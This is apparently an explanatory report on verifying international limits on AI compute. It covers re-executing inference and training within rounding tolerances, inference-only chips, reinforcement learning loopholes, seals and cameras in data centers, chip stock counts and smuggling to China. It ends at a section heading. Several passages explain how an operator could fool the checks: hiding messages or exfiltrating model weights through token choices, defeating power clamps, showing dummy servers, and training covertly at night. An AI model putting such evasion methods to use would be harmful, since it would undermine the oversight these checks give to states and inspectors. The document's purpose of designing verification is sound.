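An honest re-run can differ slightly from the original because chips round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is processing together.

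The inspector could accept small differences between recalculated and recorded values, within a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme that does this to check a company's inference and fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model). The scheme also uses hashes to show that nobody has changed the records.

But an operator can use that tolerance to hide information. A language model often has several plausible next words, and the operator could choose among them to spell out a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with careful checks, about 0.1 bit per token would get through. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

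200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 megabits per second

At this rate an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which all the chips work at full speed and the operator controls every output.

Cankaya found that most of this tolerance is unnecessary for inference. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different chips, as long as the chip type, software, model and batch size (the number of requests processed together) were the same. A major software update changed intermediate values by 1 to 5%. The only truly random results came from a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they become available. An operator would therefore have to record its set-up once and the batch size at every step, adding one number per step.

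The inspector might not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in the most complicated part of a small language model. Three server processors could handle 3,200 checks a day without imitating the rounding, or at least 30 if they had to imitate it.

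Exact comparison can also show that an operator has added extra requests to a batch, since a different batch size often changes the rounding. This doesn't always work, because batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and above about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected how the chip processed a prompt. The content of the other requests never affected the results, so an inspector who re-ran a single request could not tell what the others contained. Recording whole batches would solve this but require more storage.

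Developers can also write software that gives the same result for any batch size. According to Cankaya, an early version by Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. But with such software, the rounding no longer reveals the batch size.

The results are strong for the cases Cankaya tested, but all of them come from Nvidia chips, and the imitation program doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use. Cankaya expects the program to extend to that design because it involves the same kind of calculations.

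### Re-running part of a training run

Training is harder to repeat exactly. During the backward pass, when the chips calculate how to adjust each weight, some software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya cites DeepSeek as evidence that developers of the largest models already prefer them because repeatable runs are easier to manage.

Training also comes in much larger pieces than inference. Suppose a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP consists of 100,000 steps of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each, and the operator has saved the model's state before every step the inspector picks. Re-running 100 random steps would take 1,000 H100s about three days, and would reveal a false record with 95% probability if 3% of the steps were false. If only 0.1% were false, the inspector would need to re-run about 3,000 steps for the same probability, which would take the same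 chips nearly three months.

Checking the work in smaller pieces would help. *Trusting What You Cannot See* divides the work into blocks and records the numbers at the edges of each block, so a customer can re-run one block without the others. The customer re-runs it in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, and can spread the blocks over several such environments. The company under suspicion computes the hashes itself, but rival states would probably want independent hashes, which taps between the chips might supply.

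An operator could also invent the training history it declares to inspectors. It could train a model in a forbidden way and then construct data and code that seem to lead to the same weights. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries as another open problem.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists yet, so rules based on training computation rely on what developers report. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything about the data involved, could eventually be an alternative to re-execution. They note that recent analyses consider such proofs promising but currently impractical for the largest models.

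### Making large training runs difficult

Scher and Thiergart propose slow connections between groups of chips, which would avoid many of these problems because inspectors wouldn't have to recognize training. They would examine cables instead, much as nuclear inspectors examine the pipes in a centrifuge hall. The method needs no new chips, and the operator would have to rewire the building to train a large model efficiently.

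A more radical proposal would build the distinction into the chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, discuss a working paper that they and more than 20 other researchers published in October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train leading models, perhaps for ten years, and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but restrict some operations that training needs.

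If chips could be made to run models but not train them, permitted and prohibited work would need different equipment, and inspectors could check the type of chip instead of the code. But the chips already in data centers could still train models, so they would have to be monitored or removed. Developers can also train a model using only the operations of inference, by making small random changes to the weights and keeping the ones that help. This is usually far less efficient for large models, but the new chips would have to be designed so that it stays inefficient.

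### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference and can take up most of the computation.

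This weakens bandwidth limits. In the earlier example of a model with a trillion weights, ordinary training over a slow connection would take years because the chips have to exchange data at every step. But in reinforcement learning, one group of chips could adjust the weights while other groups generated attempts, and the first group might send out a new version of the model only 1,000 times. At 27 minutes each, the transfers would take about 19 days in total, and the other groups could keep working with the previous version during each transfer.

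An inference-only chip could likewise produce the attempts, leaving a smaller number of training-capable chips to adjust the weights.

Re-execution would catch part of this, because each adjustment changes the model's weights and its outputs would no longer match those of the approved model the operator claims to be running. But attempts by the approved model would pass every check, and the operator could use them to train a different model elsewhere. An inspector who could read the text might notice thousands of attempts at the same problem, but a customer testing the model would leave a similar record, as would a service that generates many answers and picks the best. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* mentions reinforcement learning only in a question to readers about how much hidden work would matter.

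### Work that has nothing to do with AI

Universities and companies also use AI chips to simulate weather, molecules or financial markets. Ansari reports that it may be possible to distinguish these simulations from AI work, which tends to use a high proportion of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. But some simulations also rely heavily on these instructions, and an operator could disguise training by adding other kinds of instructions.

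An inspector can re-run both simulations and AI models. Scientific programs are harder to check this way because they are much more varied, many come from outside users, and some add numbers in an unpredictable order. Moving this work to separate machines, or to clusters too small to need monitoring, might be simpler, but some universities would then have to buy equipment that they now share.

Nuclear safeguards have a comparable category. Some uranium goes into products such as alloys and ceramics, and a state can agree with the IAEA to end safeguards on it, which is reasonable if nobody can practically recover the uranium. By contrast, a chip that has finished a weather simulation can start training a model a minute later.

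### From designs to working equipment

The field has grown quickly. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop organized by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). That August, TIME published *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), about a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, compares this work with Project Vela, the American research program that developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Amodo would like many teams to build their own systems, and stresses the value of having a red team, which tries to defeat the equipment, publish its failures as well as its successes.

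The field's biggest gap is the lack of such tests. No one appears to have published measurements of overhead or error rates for network taps or training re-execution in a full-scale data center whose operator is trying to cheat. In December 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, though better tools would let the centers reopen. David isn't an expert and relied heavily on AI for research, but the assessment agrees with those of Ansari and of Baker and colleagues.

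Some researchers want to begin with inference because it is arguably easier to check than training. Inspectors would confirm that monitored chips run only approved models, which could support a general pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's effort into this. Verifying training would allow some training to continue. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need training verification because it permits some training runs under monitoring. With inference checks alone, the parties would have to ban these runs too, or keep inspectors beside the chips.

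## Seals, cameras and unattended instruments in a working data center

Few inspectorates could afford to keep people beside the chips around the clock. The IAEA mostly avoids having to do this at nuclear plants by leaving instruments there. In mid-2025 its equipment register listed about 55,600 active items, which together had cost over €259 million and supported its work in 59 states and at headquarters. Operators are alone with much of this equipment for months, so the equipment's design has to give inspectors good reason to believe the records they find when they return.

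### What makes an unattended record believable

Richter (2008), in *Containment and Surveillance*, lists the main requirements. A device must run without failure and have enough storage for the whole time inspectors are away, for example three months. It must also reveal tampering so that inspectors can recognize falsified data.

Engineers meet these requirements with several features that back each other up. The sensor and its electronics sit in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that nobody can open without leaving a trace. The electronics timestamp each record and sign it with a secret key, so an inspector can spot altered or missing records. The device keeps its own copy in case the data link fails, and a battery keeps it running during power cuts. The device also sends regular health reports, so inspectors know something is wrong if the reports stop. A second camera or detector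 often covers the same spot. The device sends its data to headquarters over a network or stores them until an inspector collects them.

The IAEA's equipment is available more than 99.9% of the time, which the agency attributes to redundancy, modular design and preventive maintenance. Remote transmission also lets the agency notice early when a system begins to deteriorate.

A signature protects data only once the device has signed it, so someone could still feed a false signal into the cable between a detector and its electronics. *Time-Domain Reflectometry for Tamper Indication in Unattended Monitoring Systems for Safeguards* (2014) describes work on this problem at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The electronics send pulses along the cable and record the echoes, which change if someone cuts the cable or attaches something to it. In 2025 the IAEA listed a system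 of this kind among new components still undergoing performance tests.

Inspectors can use a sensor that belongs to the operator. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a device that takes a secure copy of the measurements from an operator's own instrument.

### The same features beside AI chips

The table rates how well each feature would carry over to a data center. The ratings are judgments, not test results.

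| Feature | In a data center | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure around the instrument | Works unchanged | A power meter or camera needs the same kind of housing |
| Enclosure around working chips | Needs new development | Electricity, coolant and data must pass through, and technicians need access |
| Signed data | Works unchanged | The cryptography is the same, though both sides must trust the device |
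| Local storage | Unchanged for meters, adaptation for video | Busy rooms produce much more footage worth keeping |
| Backup power | Works unchanged | The instrument needs its own battery, because the operator controls the building's supply |
| Health reports | Work unchanged | Silence is suspicious in either setting |
| Redundancy | Needs adaptation | There may be thousands of points to measure |
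| Remote transmission | Needs adaptation | Long delays would use up the warning time |
| Copy of the operator's sensor data | Needs adaptation | The copy must branch off before any software the operator controls |

In some respects a data center is an easier place for instruments than a nuclear plant. It has no strong radiation to damage electronics, and it has power, cooling and network connections everywhere. A building's power meter needs little storage, since two four-byte readings per second come to about 62 megabytes in three months.

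The number of instruments could be a problem. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, eight to a server, and each of the 12,500 servers has its own power probe. If each probe worked 99.9% of the time, about 12 would be broken at any moment. As with mismatches in re-runs, inspectors would need an agreed way to tell ordinary faults from deliberate damage.

Transmission delays matter more for AI compute than for uranium, where a one-day delay hardly affects a one-month deadline. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours, so a warning that arrived a day late couldn't stop a run at that limit. A one-day delay would be tolerable for a month-long run to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

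Cryptography can't prevent an operator from manipulating what a sensor measures. A clamp around a power cable measures the net current through it. An operator could thread a second wire through the clamp, carrying current in the opposite direction, and the meter would produce a validly signed reading that was too low. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to cover the clamp and a stretch of the cable as well as the electronics.

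Enclosing the chips is much harder. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip in an enclosure designed to destroy the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A nuclear seal, by contrast, only leaves evidence for inspectors. False alarms would be expensive with this enclosure, since an H100 was worth about $30,000 in 2025.

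### What a seal proves

The IAEA's most widely used seal derives from a US Internal Revenue Service seal that the IAEA was using by 1966. It is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire, so no one can open the container without cutting the wire or damaging the cap. Inspectors traditionally sent used seals back to headquarters for examination, but the agency is now introducing a version that they can check on the spot. Electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fiber and can record when someone opens it.

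An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a particular boundary since the inspector closed it, provided no one has forged the seal or found another way in. Richter describes seals and cameras as auxiliary to material accounting because they register anomalies rather than diversions. A broken seal, for example, could result from theft or a forklift accident.

Seals suit spent fuel well because a cask can stay closed for decades. The same is true of racks of chips that are switched off. Suppose an agreement requires a state to shut down 20,000 chips. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were genuine, disconnect the power cables, and seal both the racks and the cable ends. If the seals were intact a year later and there was no other source of power, inspectors would know that the chips had computed nothing. This evidence would be about as strong as that from a sealed fuel cask, and collecting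 it would require very little new technology.

A working cluster doesn't stay closed for long, because its parts fail.

### How often technicians would open a rack

In 2024 Meta published a record of failures from the training of its largest Llama 3 model, which used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times during a 54-day period, and Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and failures in the GPUs' memory caused another 72.

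More recent evidence suggests that technicians replace chips much less often. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States. About 0.45% of the chips needed physical replacement each year.

The table below applies both records to a data center with 100,000 chips. It assumes that every counted fault requires someone to open a rack and that each rack holds 72 chips, as in one of Nvidia's newer designs.

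| Basis of the estimate | Faults per chip per year | Openings per day | Average time between openings of one rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements at the supercomputing center | 0.45% | 1.2 | 3 years |
| GPU and memory faults in the Llama 3 run | 9% | 25 | 8 weeks |
| All hardware faults in the Llama 3 run | 13.5% | 37 | 5 weeks |

The lowest estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out cables, fans, power supplies and other parts. It is also based on only about five replacements a year. The highest estimate is probably too high, because restarting a server can clear some faults without anyone touching it. The Llama 3 run used 2024 hardware at a constant heavy load, and racks of newer chips may fail at a different rate.

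At 37 openings a day, technicians would break about 13,500 seals a year in one data center, nearly half the number that IAEA inspectors verified worldwide in 2021. The lowest rate would mean about 450 openings a year, which a small team could handle.

Operators could reduce the burden by doing repairs in batches. If each fault disabled a server with eight chips and technicians came only once a week, the highest fault rate would leave about 2,100 chips, or 2% of the total, out of service by the end of the week. The average over the week would be 1%. An inspector could attend each weekly session, or watch it by video, and reseal the racks afterwards. This loss of capacity and the weekly inspection seem modest requirements for an agreement between rival states, although some training jobs might be disrupted more than the average suggests if a fault disabled a whole group of tightly connected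 chips.

After a repair, inspectors would have to confirm that the new part was genuine, add it to the register and account for the old one. They might also have to check that technicians had changed nothing else. *Development of tamper-indicating devices to support the modernization of nuclear inventory management* presents a conceptual design for seals with radio tags, which would let staff scan several items quickly without seeing each one. Such tags could speed up a recount, but a tag identifies only the object it is attached to, and someone might move the tag to another chip.

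Upgrades would interrupt the record less often but for longer. When an operator replaces a whole generation of chips, inspectors would in effect have to repeat their first inspection. According to Baker, the IAEA may make a similar demand at a nuclear plant by having the operator shut down a process line for a recount to resolve an anomaly.

### Watching the room instead of the rack

Inspectors could instead monitor the room and let technicians open the racks freely. At some fuel stores, the IAEA uses a laser curtain, which detects anything entering a defined area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask. By the end of 2024, it had installed such systems at five facilities in four states. Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining laser scanners with cameras in data centers, because an operator trying to fake the evidence would then have to deceive both at once.

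A laser curtain works best where nobody has a reason to enter. In a data hall with dozens of repairs a day, it would detect people constantly. It would be more useful around spare chips, the inspectors' equipment, or a section of the building the operator had shut down.

Cameras in a fuel store can take still pictures at intervals. The IAEA explains that this is enough where moving the material requires a crane. One of the agency's early film cameras held 7,200 frames, enough for one picture every 18 minutes over three months. In a data center, a technician could swap a small part or plug in a cable between two pictures. Inspectors would need near-continuous video, at least while people were in the room.

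Someone then has to review the footage. Richter reports that recording only when something in the scene changes can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. The reduction would be smaller in a room where people often move about. The IAEA has approved deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada and reports that it substantially reduces review time. A similar system for data centers would have to be trained to recognize ordinary repairs.

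Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centers, which makes it easier to install them and get staff used to them, but inspectors would need cameras whose recordings the operator couldn't alter. Avellar and Grunewald propose fixed cameras with a cryptographic identity certificate, each in view of at least one other camera. The IAEA's own models aren't commercially available. Avellar and Grunewald found an ordinary security camera with suitable certificates, but couldn't confirm that it also adds the time and location to its pictures. They consider AI-generated video a serious threat because an operator could replace a live feed with a synthetic one.

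Entrances may be easier to monitor than whole rooms. Scher and Thiergart discuss entrances that the two sides watch jointly. Inspectors would record every chip that enters or leaves, and wouldn't need to follow each repair. A nuclear plant can put radiation detectors at its exits, whereas guards at a data center would have to search people and open boxes. The guards would also have to know of every exit, so inspectors would first need to compare the building with its plans.

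Cameras and door checks don't show whether the equipment inside is real. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had left. A camera could have recorded the copies for months without raising an alarm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether equipment works and to examine labels for tampering.

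Inspectors also have to check their own instruments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they visit only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. This could work with small samples. In the earlier example, a secret run the size of GPT-4's training would need about 6,600 of 100,000 chips for 90 days. If the operator had disabled the monitors on the same share of racks, 6.6%, a random check of 44 racks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognize tampering and that the operator can't repair the monitors while inspectors are on their way to the rack.

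### Intact seals and changed software

Suppose a sealed cluster answers users' questions during the day and trains a secret model at night. The training program arrives through the same network cable as the questions. Every seal stays intact, and the cameras show the same racks in the same places. An inspector could truthfully report that nobody had touched the hardware, even though the operator was violating the agreement.

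At a centrifuge plant, a seal on a valve or flange can reveal that the operator has changed the pipes. The closest equivalent in a data center is a seal on the network cabling. Inspectors enforcing the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart propose could seal the network cabinets, and an intact seal would show that nobody had added a faster cable. But operators can often change a network port's speed through software, so the limit would have to come from hardware that can't exceed it.

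Seals and cameras could also protect the instruments that monitor the work itself, such as power probes, network taps and the trusted cluster that re-runs samples. Baker and colleagues want cameras partly for this purpose. A network tap is of little use if an operator can run a second cable around it, and a camera or a sealed duct guards well against that.

### When the record breaks

Inspectors occasionally need access to even well-designed instruments to service them and collect their data, so a state can weaken the record by withholding access, without breaking any seals. In 2021 Iran failed to respond to the IAEA's requests for access to its monitoring equipment. International Crisis Group reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, warned its board that this was seriously compromising the continuity of knowledge.

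The break after the attacks of June 2025 was much more serious. Until then inspectors had worked in Iran almost daily (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). A year later Grossi told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). In November 2026 the agency still couldn't locate the highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. That month the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to those sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). By the monthly schedule that AP cites, inspectors had missed about 17 checks.

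If Iran lets inspectors back in, they can still look for the uranium, measure what they find and compare it with the last verified amount, though the result may be hard to interpret. The bombing could have buried or scattered some of the material, and Iran could have moved or further enriched it.

Unmonitored computation leaves no stock that inspectors can measure later, so when they return to a data center they can only calculate the most that the chips could have done. Unlike Iran's declared stock of uranium, this maximum grows with every hour that inspectors are away. For 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, it is about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after one hour and 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> after one day. After 17 months, it would be 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup>, about 90 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

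Trustworthy logs could close such a gap. If only the data link fails, a power meter or network tap can keep recording to its own storage, and inspectors can read the records later if the device's enclosure is intact. They would still learn about a violation, though perhaps too late to stop it. If the instrument itself stops, they have to rely on other evidence. An electricity company's bills might show that the building used almost no power during the gap, which would rule out a large training run. The bills would be less helpful if the building had used its normal amount, and a state that controls the electricity company could forge them.

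An agreement could also require chips to stop whenever monitoring stops. The on-chip security blocks that Ansari describes could do this, since a chip would stop if nobody renewed its allowance. This would limit the damage from a gap in monitoring, and there is no equivalent for stored uranium. But the blocks would have to be built into new chips, and operators would worry that a faulty monitor or a hostile inspector could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computing.

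### Krawec's mapping of IAEA tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes a wider view of what could carry over. The study covers 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programs, and groups them by whether the information comes from the state, from the agency's own activities such as inspections, or from elsewhere. Krawec looked for an equivalent of each tool for model development and for compute, and then assessed its feasibility in four ways:

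- how technically complex it would be
- whether it would need cooperation between states
- which organizations would be willing and able to introduce it
- whether they could do so within about a year

The article works through three examples.

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
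| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as compute use and audits | Medium |
| Itemized list of the nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of a data center's chips, processors, memory, network equipment and cooling systems | Low |

Krawec rates hardware lists low because no central body exists that could require companies to submit them and then check them, even though a list of chips is technically simpler than an inventory of plutonium powder. The open-source database scores high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, although Krawec expects its coverage to be incomplete. The ratings are therefore a better guide to which measures people could start soon than to which would catch a determined cheat.

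Proposals for cameras and inspections at data centers often look more favorable because they rate the technology. Ansari classifies physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) assesses inspectors and cameras similarly, provided that an agreement allows physical access. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections high in effectiveness and remote video medium. All of these measures would require somebody with the authority to enter the building, which is the obstacle Krawec identifies for hardware lists.

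Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Its developers consider the highest levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible, so the strictest monitoring would require more than authority.

Two governments could exchange hardware lists and install cameras without a central body, but they would have less precedent for leaving instruments in each other's buildings. AMC Insights (2026) compared monitoring provisions across treaties and found that international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that monitor each other directly. States may have had less need for remote monitoring in the agreements they made, so the difference doesn't show that rivals can't do it. An institution would take time to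 build, however. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, some thirteen years after the agency's founding.

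## Scarce material, mass-produced chips and undeclared sites

Inspectors can install cameras and power meters only in buildings they know about. A state that wanted to break an agreement might keep its declared data centers compliant and train a banned model elsewhere. It would need untracked chips and an undetected site. A secret nuclear weapons program similarly needs untracked enriched uranium or plutonium and an undetected site.

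### Common ore and rare plants

Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, though comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often treat nuclear material as naturally rare. Mines produce more than 50,000 tonnes of uranium a year. About five tonnes is enough to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for one bomb, so a year's mining could in principle supply 10,000 bombs. But most states lack a plant to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Little more than a dozen countries have enrichment plants.

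Even these plants have been hard to control. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

AI chips have a similar bottleneck. Silicon is abundant, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. Enriched uranium, however, usually goes from the plant to a fuel factory and then to a reactor, and in most countries it stays under safeguards all the way. Chip companies sell their chips by the million to private buyers. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

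### How many chips there are

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of an H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, since installation takes time. The other four to eight million were presumably in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished data centers, where a power meter would not register them.

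Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at that time. This would help inspectors, who could learn about most of the world's AI compute from the records of five companies. But the remaining 29%, nearly six million H100-equivalents, is spread over many owners. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

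The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At this rate, chips less than two years old always make up most of the stock:

1 − 1/2.5² = 84%

An agreement that registered every new chip at the factory would cover 84% of the world's AI compute after two years, even if inspectors found no older chips. Nuclear accounting has no such advantage, because plutonium from the 1950s works as well in a bomb as plutonium made today. The 84% figure depends on chip sales continuing to grow, and an agreement might slow them. The older chips would also remain usable for several years, and a secret project would need only a small share of them.

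Newer chips are faster, so a register has to record the type of chip as well as the number. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. That is only about seven of Google's TPUv7 chips, each of which counts as about 2.3 H100s.

All these figures are outside estimates based on financial reports, company statements and press coverage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and time periods, and the upper bound is usually about twice the lower. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. A verifier with access to the manufacturers' own sales records could make much better estimates, but even a 1% error in a total of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, enough for two very large clusters.

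### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed shows how well governments and manufacturers can track chips today.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, and would be enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100s.

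Epoch AI's estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents disappearing from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the amount each might sell. The first approach gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second about 700,000.

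The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A 10% detection rate would imply eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The American think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. It estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI used much of CNAS's method for the black-market calculation.

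Customs records are a more independent source. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare one state's report of a shipment with the other state's report of its arrival. Customs figures are less reliable for such comparisons because countries can classify the same goods differently.

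In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia had long denied this (WKYU, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia sells to server makers, which sell to cloud companies, which may sell to others. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes several likely routes to users in China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

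### Horowitz and Kahn's objection

In AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that some states can withhold from others. They describe the nuclear nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. For nuclear weapons, this is plutonium and enriched uranium.

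They accept that chips are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear material, but give several reasons why control over chips is weak. Smuggling already gets around export controls. The dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. And if openly released models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

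Horowitz and Kahn overstate the natural advantage of monitoring nuclear material. They call plutonium and enriched uranium specialized minerals and describe the raw materials as geographically concentrated, but both plutonium and enriched uranium are made in industrial plants, and Khan's network showed that the technology for these plants can spread too. The nuclear cartel also depended on controlling manufacturing. Their point about algorithms is stronger, because nothing similar has happened to plutonium.

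Supporters of compute governance, such as Sastry and colleagues, reply that the chip supply is concentrated enough for governments to trace and control. Recent forecasts suggest it will stay concentrated for some years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It forecasts that without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply that year, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. China is investing heavily in the industry, so these forecasts could be too low.

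The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. An export cartel has to keep chips away from a rival, but if the United States and China agreed to monitor each other, both would keep their chips, and each would need to know only where the other country's chips were. A government can trace an item even if it can't keep others from getting it. The smuggling figures are evidence of how easily chips disappear when their owners have no duty to report them. They are weaker evidence about a system that tracked each chip from the factory, although smuggling would still be profitable.

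### What factory records would miss

Tracing chips from the factory misses those already sold. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of those chips from sales records, invoices and visits. The IAEA did something similar in South Africa, which had made nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The agency spent about two years comparing the country's declared stock of highly enriched uranium with old operating records from its enrichment plants. South Africa's government cooperated and inspectors had only a few plants to examine, whereas a chip census would have to cover thousands of buyers in many countries, including some who would want to hide that they had bought smuggled chips.

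Production inside China is harder for outsiders to trace. Nvidia's market share is weak evidence about whether Huawei could supply a secret cluster. In August 2026, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, all from Huawei's own chips. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five weeks. An agreement would therefore need inspectors at Chinese chip factories, and China would presumably ask for the same access to TSMC and Nvidia's other suppliers. Inspectors could also compare the number of finished chips with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and few companies make.

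Epoch AI's count of dedicated AI chips leaves out gaming graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, has roughly a sixth of an H100's speed at the precision common in training, and the United States restricted its export to China in 2023. Matching the speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 60,000 of these cards, each with less memory and much slower connections, which makes them awkward for training a large model. But gamers own millions of powerful cards, and no agreement could realistically register them all. Inspectors might instead look for unusually large purchases.

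### Identifying and locating a chip

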